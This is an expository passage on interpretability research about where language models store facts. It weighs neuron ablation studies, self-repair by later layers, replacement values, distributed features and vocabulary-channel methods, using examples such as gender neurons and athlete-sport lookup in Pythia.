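Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, found gender neurons in Llama-7B by comparing the prompts "The nurse is a" and "The guard is a". One neuron in layer 20 has "herself", "mother" and "woman" at the top of its list of output words and "himself", "son" and "male" at the bottom. Its activation was 1.09 on the nurse prompt and −0.03 on the guard prompt. This neuron would presumably be just as useful after "The sister is a", which fits *GKnow*'s finding that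 it is hard to remove the stereotype alone.

Yu and Ananiadou also found neurons that ranked highly for both sentences but had no interpretable connection to gender. These neurons are in the first few layers and fire on the marker that opens every text. When the researchers set the weights of two of them to zero, accuracy fell from 63.5 to 31.5 percent on reading comprehension and from 51.9 to 7.5 percent on arithmetic. The model now answered "3+5=" with "1", and the activation of a layer-19 neuron that promotes "eight" had dropped from 3.79 to 0.48.

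Anyone who tested only the nurse sentence might have counted these two as gender neurons. Yu and Ananiadou therefore choose neurons by combining two rankings, one by direct effect and one by what changes when the neuron is removed. They report that editing the chosen neurons reduced bias in five models while preserving their other abilities. However, a model can keep its reading and arithmetic scores and still lose some knowledge of factual gender, a loss that *GKnow* measures.

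The result also makes the low recurrence of Llama-7B's query neurons across prompts weaker evidence that they are specific. If two neurons are enough to cripple the model, the groups of 1,000 in the earlier test could have included those two on every prompt and still had few neurons in common.

### When later layers compensate

A component may matter even if removing it causes only a small drop. McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that a language model may compensate for an ablation. They tested a seven-billion-weight model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner plays. They removed one layer's output at a time by replacing it with that layer's output on other prompts.

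"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that when an attention layer that strongly supported the answer was removed, a later attention layer sometimes supported it more than before. This is called the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which lowered the leading answer's score in the intact model, lowered it less after the removal. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

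At that rate, removing a component that directly adds 5 points to the answer's score would lower the score by only 1.5 points. Compensation could explain why removing the 27 unreadable neurons in Qwen3-8B did less harm than removing the readable ones, if later layers made up for more of the loss of the unreadable neurons.

It is odd that a model can compensate for a removed layer, since nobody removes its layers in normal use. Training with dropout would reward having backups, but this model's training didn't use it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes break a component by accident.

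They also give two toy models of how compensation could work, both with an early unit that outputs $x$. In the first, a backup unit outputs nothing while $x$ has its normal value and supplies the missing amount when $x$ disappears. In the second, a later unit always outputs $-x$, which cancels the early unit's output, so removing the early unit removes both outputs. A single ablation leaves the total unchanged in both models, but only in the first does a backup unit switch on.

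### Counterweights

Weakening the early signal gradually can separate these two possibilities. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu did this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), using four models with seven to nine billion weights from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model had to judge whether a statement was true or false. Every true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the attribute, such as the city where a landmark stands.

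In each model they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that the verdict relied on. The core in Llama-3-8B-Instruct has "true" and "yes" among its top tokens and "false" at the bottom. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement reduced the margin for the correct verdict by 53 to 57 percent, depending on the model, but on average the models still answered correctly.

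Ahmad and colleagues then put every possible replacement value on one scale. Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the partner's, and 0 is the midpoint, which favours neither verdict.

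Zero ablation can produce almost any dose on this scale. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Zeroing it on the true statement gives a dose of −2, so the neuron now signals "false" more strongly than it does on the false statement. Zeroing it on the false statement gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the existing signal. Zeroing therefore pushes both verdicts towards "false" instead of removing the information about truth. Averaging comes close to a dose of 0 overall, but the dose can still be large for pairs with almost equal activations.

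The next step was to see how later units respond. The candidates were units (mostly neurons, with some directions in attention layers) whose projected tokens include words for truth or falsity, and the core could reach 81 of them. At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues held the core fixed, gave the later unit the activation it would have on the partner statement at the mirror-image dose, and recorded how much the margin fell. That fall is the unit's contribution $E_r$. If a unit is a backup that switches on, its contribution should stay flat until the core's signal is nearly gone. If it always opposes the core, its contribution should follow a straight line:

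$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. The paper calls the 52 with negative slopes counterweights. The other 16, called relays, passed the core's signal on. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9 percent of each unit's range.

For example, a neuron in layer 38 of the Gemma model has forms of "wrong" as its top tokens. On true statements, it lowered the margin by 1.4 in the intact model and raised it by 0.5 when the core had the partner's activations. Three-quarters of that change came from the neuron no longer opposing the correct answer, though someone who ablated the core and looked for what had changed would call it a backup neuron. A readable neuron can also work against the correct answer on the questions you would expect it to help with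 from its label.

Slopes tended to be steeper for units whose input weights better matched the core's output weights, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The same kind of match identifies query neurons. But the weights predict a unit's effect in the intact model about equally well, so these correlations aren't separate evidence about compensation.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, a response already present before any ablation. The evidence is good for the units they tested. A rival explanation, that ablation shortens the final vector and so makes the rescaling step enlarge everything that remains, accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the increase they checked. In GPT-2 Small, on the task of choosing between Mary and John, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

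The general claim goes further than the evidence. The figure of 68 out of 81 counts units selected for their labels, not their share of the total compensation. The response also levels off at doses beyond −1, where many zero ablations fall. Judging a statement differs from recalling a fact, because the prompt already contains the candidate answer. The experiments don't cover Chinchilla, so the 70 percent that McGrath and colleagues measured may or may not have the same cause.

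### Three neurons and a collapsed model

A large drop can also mean that the whole model has stopped working. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal causes this. They added random noise to a model's input 100 times, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and zeroed them in that order until perplexity on a 30-token passage rose at least tenfold.

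In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, this took between 3 and 45 neurons. Zeroing three neurons raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on Wikipedia text from 10.2 to about 22,400. In Gemma-7B, perplexity rose from 10 to $6 \times 10^{21}$. The abstract wrongly attributes this rise of 20 orders of magnitude to a 72-billion-weight model. A model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, about 256,000 for Gemma, so the damaged Gemma model was confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

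These critical neurons may be coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output, since most of them are in the part of the layer that writes to the residual stream. They are probably not hidden units, because Qin and colleagues count more than 1.1 billion neurons in the 72B model, whose feed-forward layers have only about 2.4 million hidden units. Removing hidden units can cause similar but less complete damage, as the two general neurons in Llama-7B show.

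Another of their conclusions is uncertain because they removed the neurons cumulatively. Perplexity stayed near normal as they zeroed the first neurons and then jumped, which they interpret as a tightly coupled group failing together. But the curves would look the same if zeroing the last neuron alone were enough to cause the jump.

Three of the largest models scored exactly zero on seven benchmarks after the neurons were removed, including a test of short factual questions on which they had scored 24 to 37 percent. Some of the other benchmarks are multiple-choice, where guessing would earn some points, so the models had evidently stopped giving usable answers.

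Qin and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France while zeroing its three critical neurons one after another, and the third removal destroyed the answer. An experimenter who tested only this question could wrongly report that three neurons carry the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Removing randomly chosen neurons as a control wouldn't expose the error, because the random set would almost never include one of the three.

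A few further measurements would expose it. If a removal destroys the answer to the Tim Duncan question, one would expect roughly the following:

| Measurement after the removal | One fact is lost | A shared ability is lost | The whole model is damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on ordinary text | About the same | Slightly higher | Far higher |
| Other questions about sports | Correct | Often wrong | Wrong |
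| Arithmetic and reading | About the same | About the same | Much worse |
| Typical wrong answer | "tennis" | A word that isn't a sport | A fragment or a very common word |

The changes in the middle column are the easiest to miss. The gender neurons belong there, and the loss of a few pronouns might barely affect a general benchmark or a perplexity score. Tests for these changes have to use examples similar to the target, with the same kind of answer or the same sentence structure.

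Removing the 27 neurons seems unlikely to have damaged the model generally. The neurons that Yang and colleagues list are in late layers, and the model still answered correctly more than half the time when 27 other high-scoring neurons were removed. Measuring perplexity with the neurons removed would settle whether there was general damage, and it takes very little compute.

### The replacement value changes the verdict

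Removing a neuron means replacing its value with another, such as zero. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) separate two kinds of harm this can do. Deletion is the loss of the information the neuron carried about the prompt, and only this harm measures what the neuron contributed. Spoofing is the harm from false information in the replacement value, for example when a neuron represents whether a statement is true and zero means "false".

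To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's value with the constant that does the least damage over a whole set of prompts:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(x; a)$ is its prediction with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. No replacement that ignores the prompt does less damage on average than the best constant. This includes random replacements, because their expected damage is an average over constants that each do at least as much damage as the best one.

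In GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task, replacing the output of a typical attention head or feed-forward layer with the best constant did 11 percent as much damage as zeroing it, 18 percent as much as resampling it and 33 percent as much as replacing it with its average. By this measure, spoofing caused most of the damage from the standard methods.

Li and Janson then applied the idea to factual recall in GPT-2 XL. An earlier method, causal tracing, hides the subject of a prompt by adding random noise to its tokens, then restores one part of the model at a time to see which part brings the answer back. Li and Janson replaced the subject's tokens with an optimised constant instead. Restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20 percent of the lost probability with noise, but restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 43 percent with the constant. Groups centred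 on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 7 percent with noise and under 2 percent with the constant. The same model, on the same kind of prompts, therefore looked much more localised when they hid the subject differently.

This experiment removed subjects and restored layers, so it provides no direct evidence about single neurons. The method also can't be used on a single prompt, because the best constant would be the neuron's original activation there. Testing the 27 neurons in Qwen3-8B would require questions about many sports. If every question were about a basketball player, the best constant would preserve the "basketball" signal, and the neurons would appear unnecessary.

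Results from gender neurons give no simple rule for which method has smaller side effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, setting the top 50 to their average activations lowered the probability of the correct factual gender by 3.3 points, compared with 11.6 points for setting them to zero. In OLMo-7B, averaging lowered it by 32.5 points, more than twice the 13.9-point drop on the stereotyped prompts. Tests on Llama alone could have suggested that averaging has only minor side effects.

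Removal can also make important units look irrelevant. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) studied a multilingual version of BERT. Their "neurons" are the 768 dimensions of the vector that represents a word at a given layer. Other researchers had ranked these dimensions by how well a separate classifier could use them to predict a property like tense or gender. Antverg and Belinkov pointed out that a classifier may find information the model never uses, so they changed the dimensions to see how that affected the model.

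Zeroing dimensions was a poor test. Zeroing about 400 of them in layer 2 usually left the output unchanged. When 600 to 700 were zeroed, the model made many errors, but most were meaningless punctuation, which suggests general damage.

They then tried to change a Spanish word's gender by what they called translation, which shifts the chosen dimensions from the average for one gender towards the average for the other. Zeroing the top 50 dimensions in layer 2 produced errors on 1 percent of words, none of them the right word in the wrong gender. Translating the same 50 produced errors on 49 percent, and 37 percent of all words came out as the same word in the other gender. Zeroing alone would have suggested that the model did not use these dimensions.

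Translation has the opposite weakness. Antverg and Belinkov moved the highest-ranked dimension by eight times the average difference between the genders, or a dose of about −15 on the scale Ahmad and colleagues later proposed. Smaller steps changed fewer words in the intended way. Pushing the 50 dimensions that far can change a word's gender, but this doesn't show how much the model relies on them at their normal values.

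## Evidence that facts are spread over many neurons

A large model almost certainly knows more facts than it has neurons, so at least some neurons must serve several facts. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, guess that GPT-3 knows more facts than its 4.7 million neurons. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and at the estimated limit of 2 bits per weight it could store about 35 billion facts of 10 bits each, or more than 7,000 per neuron. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, make the same argument about Gemma-2 2B, which has about 230,000 neurons and learned from roughly 2 trillion tokens. The number of tokens is a poor measure of the number of facts, since most text repeats things or states no fact, but it exceeds the number of neurons by so much that this hardly matters.

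The argument shows that many neurons must be polysemantic, but not that each fact needs many neurons. Suppose a model stores 100,000 facts in 1,000 neurons, using five randomly chosen neurons for each fact, and loses a fact only when at least three of its five neurons are removed. Each neuron then helps store about 500 facts. Removing all five neurons for one fact deletes that fact. About 2,500 other facts lose one neuron and about 20 lose two, but all of these survive. An experimenter would find that the five neurons are necessary and specific to the fact, and that removing five random neurons leaves it intact, even though none of the five is reserved for that fact.

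A model wouldn't run out of combinations if it used only five neurons per fact, because 1,000 neurons contain about 8 trillion groups of five. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a layer can represent, and later layers can read, may grow exponentially with its number of neurons. Counting therefore can't determine whether a typical fact uses five neurons or five thousand. That requires studying how a model retrieves particular facts.

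### How Pythia looks up an athlete's sport

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to do this for facts like Tim Duncan's sport. They studied how Pythia-2.8b names the sports of 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players. They included only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

They were fairly successful at locating the lookup. Attention in the first two layers gathers the parts of the name at its last token. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 (counting from 0) turn the combined name into a vector from which a simple linear formula can read the sport. Some attention heads in later layers then carry the sport to the end of the prompt. To check this, the Google DeepMind team replaced parts of the model with simpler versions and measured how often the result still picked the right sport out of three:

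| Version of the model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Intact | 100% |
| A linear formula, taken from one attention head's weights, replaces everything after the lookup | 98% |
| The same, without the text before the name and with attention averaged out from layer 2 onwards | up to 94% |
| The same, stopping after layer 6 | 85% |

The model therefore looks up the sport as soon as it processes the name, whatever question follows. Five feed-forward layers with about 50,000 neurons perform most of this lookup.

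The roles of individual neurons were much harder to establish. The lookup can't just add up evidence from the two names, because "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" should both lead to basketball while "Michael Duncan" should not. A single neuron could detect Michael Jordan by firing only when it receives both "Michael" and "Jordan". Using one neuron per athlete would be wasteful, so the Google DeepMind team tested a version in which each neuron fires for many athletes and each athlete activates many neurons. A neuron shared by Jordan and Duncan would also fire for "Tim Jordan", but such errors would mostly cancel out across neurons.

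The five layers depend on one another, contrary to this account, in which the neurons read the name directly and the layers work independently. When the team blocked what one layer passed to another but left its direct contribution intact, performance dropped, especially when they blocked the output of layer 2.

The account also implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about an athlete, since their job is to recognise the name. The team found nine facts that Pythia knew about Michael Jordan, set each neuron to its average in turn, and recorded the effect on each fact. A neuron's effect on one fact was almost unrelated to its effect on another. The one exception was a pair of years, 1984 for the draft and 1992 for the Olympics. This test covers a single athlete, and later layers may have compensated for some of the removals. (*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* later reported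 neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that affect several facts about one subject, so model families may differ here.)

For a more direct test, they measured how much a neuron responds to a full name beyond its response to the parts. If $m$ is its average activation, the excess for Michael Jordan is

$$m(\text{Michael Jordan}) - m(\text{other Jordans}) - m(\text{other Michaels}) + m(\text{neither name})$$

A neuron that fires only for the full name scores 1, one that adds up the two parts scores 0, and one that fires for either part scores −1. If the neurons that write the sport also recognise the athlete, the extra response to the full name, beyond the sum of the responses to its parts, should arise inside them. At the median, only about 23 percent of it did, because earlier neurons had already combined the two parts.

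The team then considered whether the early layers scramble each name into a code unlike any other name's, which later layers look up. If so, the sport should be unreadable at first and then appear suddenly. Instead, it became readable fairly gradually, and accuracy was already about 50 percent before the lookup (guessing would give 33). The scrambling idea still seems partly right, because the trained layers mixed the two names much more thoroughly than layers with shuffled weights did.

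After six or seven months of full-time work, Nanda and colleagues gave up on a neuron-level explanation. They suspect there is little to find, because knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict that George Brett plays baseball, so a network that memorises both facts doesn't need intermediate steps that a person could interpret. In a later review, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and said they had moved him away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models.

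A failed search is weak evidence that facts are spread over many neurons, because the team tested only a few hypotheses. The 1,500 facts in this case also don't need to share neurons, since there are 50,000 neurons, although the team expects that Pythia knows more than 50,000 facts in total. It is better evidence that the lookup takes several layers that build on one another, and that no small group of neurons seemed to account for it.

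### Features made of many neurons

If a fact corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, looking for such patterns may help. Sparse autoencoders, which supplied the learned features in Arora and colleagues' comparison, do this by learning to copy a model's activations through a much wider middle layer. They are trained to use only a few of that layer's units at a time, so each unit tends to represent one recurring pattern, which can involve many neurons.

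Chen and colleagues, who proposed degenerate knowledge neurons, compared features with neurons in Gemma-2 2B and 9B, using the same dataset of facts as Dai and colleagues. They removed the features or neurons most active for a fact and measured what share of the answer's probability was lost. They also asked GPT-4o mini to predict when each feature or neuron would fire, and used the correlation between the predicted and real activations as an interpretability score. The neuron figures below are calculated from the ratios they report.

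| | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Probability lost, all strongly active units removed | about 45% | about 85% |
| Probability lost, one unit removed | about 20% | about 60% |
| Average interpretability score | about 0.15 | about 0.6 |

Features were also more selective. Chen and colleagues took features and neurons associated with five types of fact and varied the share of prompts about those types. When none of the prompts were about them, the features were mostly inactive, but the neurons were still active. The researchers also taught the models 1,500 made-up private facts, then erased them using either features or neurons. Erasure with features carried over to new wordings about 70 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent with neurons, and did less harm to unrelated answers.

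These results fit distributed storage, but the comparison favours features in at least two ways. First, the features in the table describe the residual stream after a feed-forward layer, which includes everything that attention and earlier layers have written. Removing one can therefore delete the output of many components, whereas removing a neuron deletes only its own. Features of the feed-forward activations are a fairer comparison, and removing those did slightly less damage, though still much more than removing neurons. Second, to remove a feature, Chen and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's copy of them, minus that feature. The copy is never perfect, so its errors may account for some of the damage.

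The figures for neurons are also better than the comparison makes them look. If every neuron contributed about equally, removing one of 230,000 could not cut an answer's probability by a fifth. In Arora and colleagues' work on subject-verb agreement, neurons gave circuits as small as features did, which is another reason not to assume that features always outperform neurons.

### One layer of GPT-2 Small

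In *Darkness Visible* (April 2026), Balogh asked whether the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small contains facts in a form that only shows when many neurons act together. He ran 160 factual prompts, added the layer's neurons back one by one from largest output to smallest, and projected their combined output onto the vocabulary. He measured the size of each neuron's output as its activation times the length of its output weight vector. This ordering doesn't use the answer, so it avoids the circularity of choosing neurons because they promote an answer such as "basketball".

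The right answer reached the top ten for only 18 of the 160 prompts, and its median rank was about 1,900. The successes were mostly phrases with few possible endings, such as "300,000 km per", which continues with "second". For the 15 prompts about capitals, the median rank was 14,960 out of about 50,000 tokens, and no right answer reached the top ten. Balogh concludes that attention has already put the answer in the residual stream, and that the layer strengthens or weakens what is there rather than retrieving facts.

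A layer can still help the model produce the correct answer when that answer ranks low in the layer's own output. Suppose the layer adds 3 points to "Paris", 1 point each to "Rome" and "London", and 4 points to 6,000 words that could never complete a sentence about France's capital. "Paris" would rank 6,001st in the layer's output, even though the layer increased its lead over "Rome" and "London" by 2 points. Measuring the change in that lead would reveal the layer's contribution, which a rank over the whole vocabulary doesn't show.

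Balogh describes the layer's knowledge as entangled across roughly 3,040 neurons. These are the neurons left over after he assigned roles, such as detecting paragraph breaks or suppressing wrong candidates, to 27 others. They may share a distributed code, or they may do many separate things that nobody has identified.

The result is weak evidence about where larger models store facts, because it covers only the final layer of a 12-layer model with 124 million weights, and Balogh found that this layer is unusual. Its five core neurons fire on almost exactly the same tokens, with an overlap of up to 0.998 between pairs, while no pair in any other layer exceeded 0.384. He expects deeper models to have a similar structure in their final layer but hasn't tested this. He also accepts earlier evidence that feed-forward layers in the middle of a model promote correct answers. The neurons that Yang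 and colleagues list for the Duncan prompt are in layers 27 to 29 of 36, so a finding about the final layer doesn't apply to them. The finding is consistent with the early lookup that *Fact Finding* reported.

### Several word lists in one neuron

Sharing also affects what we can infer about a neuron's function from its top tokens. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduced ROTATE, a method that splits one neuron's weights into several directions, each with its own list of words.

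They start from the scores $z$ that a vector of weights gives to all the tokens when one projects it onto the vocabulary. If the vector represents one topic, a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are near zero. Kurtosis measures this:

$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 0. If one token out of 1,000 scores 1 and the others score 0, the kurtosis is about 995.

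ROTATE looks for a direction $v$ that has high kurtosis but stays close to the neuron's weights $w$, by minimising

$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(vU)\big) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$$

Here $U$ is the unembedding matrix, arranged so that $vU$ lists the token scores, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. The method then hides the tokens that made the direction stand out and searches again, 50 times in all. Avrahamy and colleagues call each direction a vocabulary channel.

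One of their examples is neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it. Its activation is positive on code and technical text about negation, where it promotes words like "negative" and "positive". On sentences such as "it wasn't until 1817", its activation is negative, and it promotes "wasn't", "until" and "waiting". A list of the tokens it promotes when positive would omit this second group. Cammarata, who treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately, could reasonably count it as two interpretable poles.

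Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels by removing one from a neuron's input weights. The neuron then mostly stopped firing on text that matched the channel but still fired on other text. They also had the model describe a neuron's output weights in words. Removing a channel made that channel's words 87 to 90 percent less frequent in these descriptions, while removing another channel of the same neuron made them slightly more frequent. ROTATE also finds nearly the same channels from different random starting points.

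In a sample of 20 neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues found that 97.1 percent of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the original projection. They take this as a sign that the usual projection hides most of what a neuron encodes. But the median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, and tokens picked at random would have a median of about 128,000. By this measure alone, the channels' tokens have almost no connection to the neuron, so the evidence that they belong to it has to come from the removal tests. The sample also used input weights, whereas the labels in factual ablations come from output weights.

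ROTATE suggests that a readable list of top tokens often describes a neuron incompletely. A neuron labeled "basketball" may also promote several unrelated groups of words. This would make little difference on the Duncan prompt, since none of those words is a plausible answer. The label could be right about the neuron's effect on that prompt but still mislead readers into thinking the neuron promotes only basketball words.

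An unreadable neuron could also have a clear "basketball" channel that is weaker than some of its other channels. If some of Yang and colleagues' 27 control neurons do, the contrast between readable and unreadable neurons is less sharp than it looks. Running ROTATE on both groups would be feasible, since it takes four to seven hours to process a whole layer on one graphics processor.

Some neurons seem to have a single topic. An earlier study had picked out neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that each represent one concept, and the typical one had a higher kurtosis than 90 to 95 percent of random neurons from the same layers. ROTATE can only find functions that correspond to words, so it would miss entropy neurons, for example, which affect the model's confidence.

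### Neurons for rare words

Specialised neurons can also come in large groups. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) set each neuron in the last feed-forward layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models to its average activation and measured how much the model's prediction error changed on rare tokens. When they ranked the neurons by influence, about 1 percent had far more than expected from the trend among the rest. They found no such group for common tokens.

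The neurons in this group tend to fire together. Liu and colleagues counted the independent directions needed to describe 95 percent of the variation in a group's activations. In the five models they report, the count for this group was 72 to 81 percent of the number of neurons, compared with 82 to 90 percent for random neurons.

They also conclude, on weaker evidence, that the group is dispersed through the layer and doesn't form a distinct module. They linked neurons whose activations carry information about each other and scored how cleanly the resulting network splits into clusters. The rare-token neurons scored higher than random neurons in all five models (for example, 0.39 against 0.17 in the smallest Pythia model), but the difference was statistically significant in only one. This is weak evidence that there is no difference, because if chance alone decided which group scored higher,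 the rare-token neurons would score higher in all five models only about once in 32 tries.

The distance between such neurons within a layer is also meaningless, because shuffling a feed-forward layer's neurons along with their weights doesn't change what the layer does. "Dispersed" can only mean that the neurons don't form tight groups by activity, and the clustering test leaves that uncertain.

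The more important finding for factual recall is that a specialised function can involve dozens of neurons at once and apply to many words. Names are often rare tokens, so removing some of these neurons might ruin the answers to many questions about people and places even if the neurons store no facts about them.

### When a spread-out store leans on a few neurons

Despite its negative conclusion, the *Fact Finding* project turned up a striking single neuron. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 of Pythia fires more for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from the other two sports 89 percent of the time. Setting it to its average lowered the typical probability of the right answer for baseball players from about 85 to 75 percent, and setting it to zero lowered it to about 57 percent. (The Google DeepMind team reports these results as losses, from which the probabilities follow.)

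The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal that earlier neurons produce. It is also polysemantic, firing on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "goalkeeping" as well as on baseball. The model depends noticeably on this one neuron for hundreds of answers, but the lookup that distinguishes one athlete from another involves neurons across five layers.

A layer can even depend on a few neurons for each answer when every neuron stores part of every fact. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, show how to build such a layer without any training. Each of the $F$ facts pairs an input vector $x_i$ (for "France", say) with an output vector $y_i$ (for "Paris"). Neuron $k$ has two sets of random input weights, $a_k$ and $g_k$, and its activation is the product of their responses. Its output weights add up all the answers, each in proportion to how strongly the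 neuron responds to the matching input:

$$m_k(x) = (a_k \cdot x)(g_k \cdot x), \qquad v_k = \frac{1}{F}\sum_i m_k(x_i)\, y_i$$

In *MLPs are Hebbians*, when the layer receives $x_j$, neuron $k$ contributes the right answer multiplied by the nonnegative factor $m_k(x_j)^2 / F$, plus a mix of other answers. Across neurons, the contributions to the right answer add up and the other answers largely cancel. The number of weights needed grows with the number of facts at close to the slowest rate information theory allows, so the layer can hold more facts than it has neurons. The paper edits facts by replacing the layer with a newly built one.

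This store is about as distributed as one could design, but its neurons contribute very unequally because each contribution depends on the square of the activation. With random weights like these, the most active 1 percent of neurons supply about 21 percent of the push towards the right answer, and the most active 10 percent supply about two-thirds. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, removing the 100 most active takes away about a fifth of the push, whereas removing 100 random neurons takes away about a hundredth. Losing a fifth can be enough to change the model's answer if the right answer's lead over the alternatives is small.

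The 100 neurons would also look specific to one fact, because two unrelated inputs would share only about one of their 100 most active neurons. Removing the set for one fact would therefore usually leave another intact. So even if every neuron in a layer helps store every fact, removing the selected neurons can cause a large drop and leave answers to other questions intact, while removing random neurons does no harm.

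The construction shows that facts can be stored this way, but Garcia and colleagues leave the question of whether trained models do so to future work. If each fact had a different answer, a neuron in the constructed layer would have unrelated answers as its top tokens, whereas the top tokens of the neuron in layer 29 of Qwen3-8B include "basketball", "baskets" and "Basket". Late layers in Qwen3-8B must therefore be organised differently, at least in part. But a store of this kind in the early layers, at the athlete's name, could still supply the signal that later makes the readable neurons fire.
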